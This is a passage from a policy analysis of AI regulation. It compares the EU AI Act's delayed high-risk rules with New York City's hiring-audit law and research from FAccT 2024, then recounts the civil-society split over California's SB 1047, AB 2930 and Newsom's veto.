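| Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas, including rights assessments | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
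| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

The bans therefore apply in late 2026, but the duties meant to prevent discrimination in hiring, credit and benefits do not. Employers and lenders must still obey older laws against discrimination.

The delay may also leave more systems permanently outside the rules. A system on the market before the rules for its category take effect is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling copies of it. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could benefit from this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

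The best argument for waiting is that companies lacked the technical standards they were supposed to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The Council said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), that the changes would give businesses legal certainty and make the rules more consistent across the EU. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real.

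Some of the other changes help fairness work. A new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and broadens the permission to use sensitive data. Developers and users of any AI system can now do so where strictly necessary to find or correct bias that could cause serious harm or illegal discrimination. The article already applies, so a lender can lawfully run the test on Roma applicants more than a year before the Act requires anyone to look for bias.

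Other changes make outside scrutiny harder. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems exempt under Article 6(3), but negotiators kept it, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. They did shorten the form. A developer must still state which exemption it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning. Equality bodies that want documents under the Act must now go through the regulator, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

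### New York City's experiment

Nobody yet knows how well the EU's high-risk rules work. New York City has tried something similar, and researchers presented early evidence about it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting in the field, held in Rio de Janeiro on 3–6 June 2024. The conference fell between the Council's approval of the AI Act and the Act's entry into force.

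The city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use it must have an independent bias audit every year to check whether results differ by race and sex. They must publish the audit results and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not forbid employers from using a tool that does badly in the audit.

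Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such software and others may have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students did not find it.

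Many employers could also have decided that the law did not cover them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

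An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Employers also have a fair complaint, since no federal rule prevents the figures they publish from being used against them. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than the usual warning level for discrimination, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results had not published them.

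Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024), which won one of the conference's best-paper awards. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the study, reported that the team could find only about 20 employers in the city with a published audit.

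*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an employer may leave some historical data out of a published audit, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the omission.

A later official review suggests that enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its checks on employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised more active enforcement.

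The EU avoided some of New York's mistakes. Its law places duties on the developers of hiring tools as well as on employers, and it covers tools that rank people even if a human makes the final decision. A developer that claims an exemption must leave a record. But New York requires an outside audit and publication of the results, and the EU requires neither for hiring tools. European regulators will have to find biased tools largely through the developers' own paperwork, so their willingness to check it matters more than it did in New York.

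### What an impact ratio can show

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. That is well below 0.8, which American regulators have long used as a warning level, known as the four-fifths rule.

Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Jiahao Chen argued at FAccT that computer scientists had mistaken this rule of thumb for the law. US law recognises disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms one group even if nobody intended it. But a low ratio is only the start of the legal inquiry. An employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job, and the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. Watkins and Chen found that popular fairness software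 had reduced this inquiry to one number, with 0.8 as a pass mark.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. A tool that advances three of ten women and five of ten men has a ratio of 0.6, but with so few applicants the difference could easily be due to chance. A tool that advances 4,500 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.9, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A court might take the second case more seriously. The ratio is still useful for deciding where to look first, and applicants have no better public figure.

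New York relied on other laws to punish the discrimination that its audits uncovered. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so applicants now depend more on private lawsuits and on state and city law.

Finding a disparity also raises the question of whether a company may legally correct it. Papers at the conference gave both answers, judging by the titles in ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers*. Robert Lee Poe and Soumia Zohra El Mestari argued that adjusting automated hiring to equalise results between groups can itself conflict with non-discrimination law. Hilde Weerts and colleagues argued in effect that many such adjustments prevent discrimination and should not count as preferential treatment, because the uncorrected system was never neutral. The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data does not settle whether these adjustments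 are lawful.

### How far the two communities mixed

FAccT belongs mainly to the AI ethics community, but its 2024 programme also included work by people concerned with catastrophic risks. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to a model's inner workings and to information about how it was built, because they will miss serious problems if they can only send it questions and read its answers. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed ways to track AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These included giving each agent an identifier and logging its activity.

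Anthropic, a company founded around AI safety, presented a study with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. This model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on other tests. The study combined Anthropic's training method with the ethics community's long-standing demand that the public have a say in how AI behaves.

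In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how common such mixing was at 12 conferences, including FAccT, from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from about 102,000. Classified by keyword, 44.6% were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics and 9.5% were a mixture. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were within one community.

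If the authors on each side had chosen partners at random, about half would have done so. The separation is therefore real, but the headline figure exaggerates it because it describes only the more specialised half of the field. About 51% of the authors had worked on both subjects, and the published percentages fit together exactly when those authors' collaborations are left out.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities depends on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the way academics collaborate in general. The length of the chains is better evidence of distance, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared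 with 21.5% after shuffling.

The papers from Rio fit this pattern. Casper's and Chan's papers have five authors in common, and the two New York studies share two, but nobody worked on both a safety paper and a New York one. Counting co-authors would miss a point of agreement between the groups, though. Casper's team and Groves's separately identified the same problem, that auditors cannot judge a system if its owner decides what they may see.

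## How civil-society groups divided over California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire auditors. It was meant to prevent catastrophes, the main concern of the AI safety community. Unions and feminist groups came to support the bill, while some digital-rights groups that often campaign against large technology companies opposed it, as those companies did.

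### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would check compliance. The bill also protected employees who reported violations, and it proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own.

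SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Other grave harms to public safety and security counted if they were of comparable severity.

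SB 1047 left discrimination to other laws. Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian German soldiers would not have counted as a "critical harm" under the bill. A biased hiring tool would not have counted either, even if it cost rejected applicants more than $500 million in wages, because the damage would not have come from a cyberattack or from crimes committed by an AI with little human oversight.

On 15 August 2024 Wiener accepted a set of amendments, many of which Anthropic had suggested. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors. The main changes were these:

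| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
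| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions; full versions available to the attorney general |
| People who modify someone else's covered model | Duties depended on computing power used | No duties below $10 million of computing |

Eleveld and Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that had admired the original bill. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they complained that the amended bill let the state sue a developer only after a disaster, and compared this to waiting for an oil spill before acting against a negligent driller. They overstated the change, since the attorney general could still act on an imminent risk and ask a court for an injunction. But a developer that ignored its own protocol and happened to cause no harm would probably have paid no penalty.

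### Who took which side

Of the bill's three sponsors, only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was clearly part of the AI safety community. The other two were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, and Encode Justice, a youth group that works on AI policy. Most of the supporters registered with the Assembly committee in June were AI safety groups, start-ups and investors, but the list also included the large union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of the bill, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

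The register listed the digital-rights group EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, under "support if amended". The label is misleading for EFF, because in a letter dated 26 March, EFF (2024) asked legislators to cut the bill down to CalCompute, which would have removed nearly every duty on developers. Legislators kept those duties, and EFF opposed the final bill. After the veto, EFF (2024) counted the bill's defeat among the year's victories, alongside the defeat of a bill on police use of facial recognition. The register does not record what amendments Oakland Privacy wanted.

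Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone may download and modify. On 8 August it wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell worked. They supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). They sent the letter a week before the amendments, so it does not show what EleutherAI or Hugging Face thought of the final text. Mozilla responded to the final text in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), which asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do to open-source AI and to pursue alternatives.

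The June register does not list two prominent AI ethics organisations, the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Their absence does not show whether they supported or opposed the bill.

All 19 outright opponents on that register were businesses or business groups, including TechNet, whose members included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI also criticised the bill directly. Anthropic was the exception among the large developers, and told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

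### Vague duties and self-certification

In a March letter, EFF objected in detail to the bill's wording. At the time, the bill defined a safety incident as a model engaging in a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", without defining "sustained sequence" or "unsafe behavior". By June legislators had removed both phrases, but they kept the clause on harms of "comparable severity", although EFF had asked who would decide what was comparable and by what measure.

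The letter also borrowed an argument from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that safety is a property of a model. A phishing email may contain only a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails. The same difficulty could arise with a critical harm, because an attack on a power grid might begin with one such email. The August amendments partly met this objection, because they would have made a developer responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. An ordinary email that the attacker could easily have written would be unlikely to meet that test.

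EFF also objected on privacy grounds, because companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify certain customers, keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. But the requirement would have applied only to customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have affected very few people.

After the veto, EFF called the bill's self-certification mechanism "shaky", but the bill required more than self-certification. Although developers would have written their own protocols, chosen their own tests and judged whether the remaining risk was reasonable, they would also have had to hire outside auditors. Under the amendments, the state would have set binding rules for auditors and could have sought penalties from any who knowingly misled it. Auditors might still have struggled to get data, as they did in New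 York. EFF's preferred remedy would have left developers with none of these duties, whereas the Transparency Coalition wanted stronger enforcement.

### Open models

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community." Garrison Lovely, a journalist who favoured the bill, quoted her in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) and replied that Wiener had amended the bill to make clear that developers did not have to be able to shut down open models. This matches the committee's analysis, under which the duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Lovely also noted that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm fighting the bill, had invested in Li's start-up, which is a reason to read her article carefully but does not refute her argument.

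Critics of the bill had a better argument about liability, because a developer that publishes a model cannot take it back or stop others from removing its safeguards, which can take little further training. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It estimated from OpenAI's guidance that about 200,000 more, or one for every 65 million in the original training, could begin to change how such a model behaved. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would remain safe after other people had extensively retrained it.

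The move to "reasonable care" meant that nobody had to give a guarantee, but a cautious company might still have withheld its most capable models. Universities and small firms would then have lost access to them, although the bill placed no duties on those who only used a model. Supporters could answer that withholding a model was right if it could help someone build a biological weapon. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how many models companies would have withheld.

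### Catastrophe and present harms

EFF's broadest objection was that a focus on "speculative, long-term, catastrophic outcomes" drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Sarah Myers West of AI Now had made a similar point, though not about SB 1047, when she called talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room", meant to prevent meaningful action in the present.

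EFF gave machines "going rogue and taking over the world" as its example of what the bill was about, but the bill covered more than that. Two of the three specific harms in its definition, weapons and cyberattacks, could involve people misusing AI, and $500 million in damage is far short of a global catastrophe.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, called choosing between short-term and long-term risks a "false choice", because both camps faced the same powerful companies. Lovely reported her answer in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, an article in his newsletter Obsolete, and added that industry was the bill's main opponent. If companies were promoting fears of catastrophe to avoid regulation, they would have had little reason to fight a law based on those fears.

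This is a good reply to Myers West's suspicion about motives but a weaker one to EFF. Legislators have limited time, and a bill can use it up no matter who opposes it. Lovely conceded that SB 1047 might be using up political capital that other efforts needed. A bill against algorithmic discrimination that was before the same legislature is the obvious place to look for such an effect.

### AB 2930

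Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930 to regulate software that makes, or substantially influences, important decisions about people. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it in July, the bill covered jobs, housing, education, credit, government benefits and parts of criminal justice. Developers and users would have had to assess these tools for discrimination every year, and users would also have had to tell people about the software and explain its decisions. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the user would have had to stop using the tool until it had reduced the risk. New York City did not require this of employers.

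TechEquity Action and Legal Aid at Work supported AB 2930, while Google and the life insurers' trade association opposed it. In mid-August, the same week as the changes to SB 1047, senators narrowed AB 2930 to employment, removed state and local agencies from its scope and ended the attorney general's power to enforce it. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported both sets of changes without suggesting that one had caused the other. AB 2930 died without a final vote, minutes before the session ended on 31 August.

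No public evidence ties the failure of AB 2930, Bauer-Kahan's bill on algorithmic discrimination, to the fight over SB 1047, and the timing makes a simple link less likely. Her earlier bill on the subject, AB 331, had failed in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The legislature finished with SB 1047 on 29 August, so the two bills were not competing for the last hours of the session. Bauer-Kahan evidently did not see them as rivals either, since her committee had strengthened SB 1047 in June by requiring outside audits.

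AB 2930 also had its own problems. Consumer Watchdog reported that Workday, a maker of human-resources software, appeared to have influenced the original draft, and that the state's privacy agency had hesitated to support the bill. One bill could still have affected the other in subtler ways, for example by leaving advocates or legislators short of time, but opposition from the technology industry is enough to explain why both were weakened.

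### Newsom's veto

The Senate gave SB 1047 final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had already urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did so on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill did not take account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. This criticism is close to the reasoning behind the EU AI Act, which regulates AI mainly by its use. Newsom wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems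 could do.

Although Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

Newsom's point about size was valid but limited. From 2027 the state could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, and the committee had acknowledged that dangerous models might one day cost less than that. But this was a reason to extend the bill to more models, while his complaint that the bill covered basic functions was a reason to narrow it. Senator Scott Wiener's office made much the same criticism in its reply to the veto, and added that voluntary commitments by AI companies were unenforceable.

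Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. This is some evidence against EFF's fear that attention to catastrophic risks would crowd out other concerns about AI. But the legislature never sent him AB 2930, which dealt with the kind of critical decisions he said SB 1047 overlooked.

Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Accountable Tech and EFF both campaign against the power of those companies.

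### Later laws

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The bill had also required independent audits, but that requirement was removed before it passed, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

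Bills against algorithmic discrimination have had less success. Bauer-Kahan tried again with AB 1018, which, like her earlier bill, covered decisions well beyond hiring. It passed the Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September, and she held it over to the 2026 session. Its main requirements were not due to take effect before 2027.

Colorado had gone further in May 2024, when it passed the first broad state law on the subject. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, but in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty and relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
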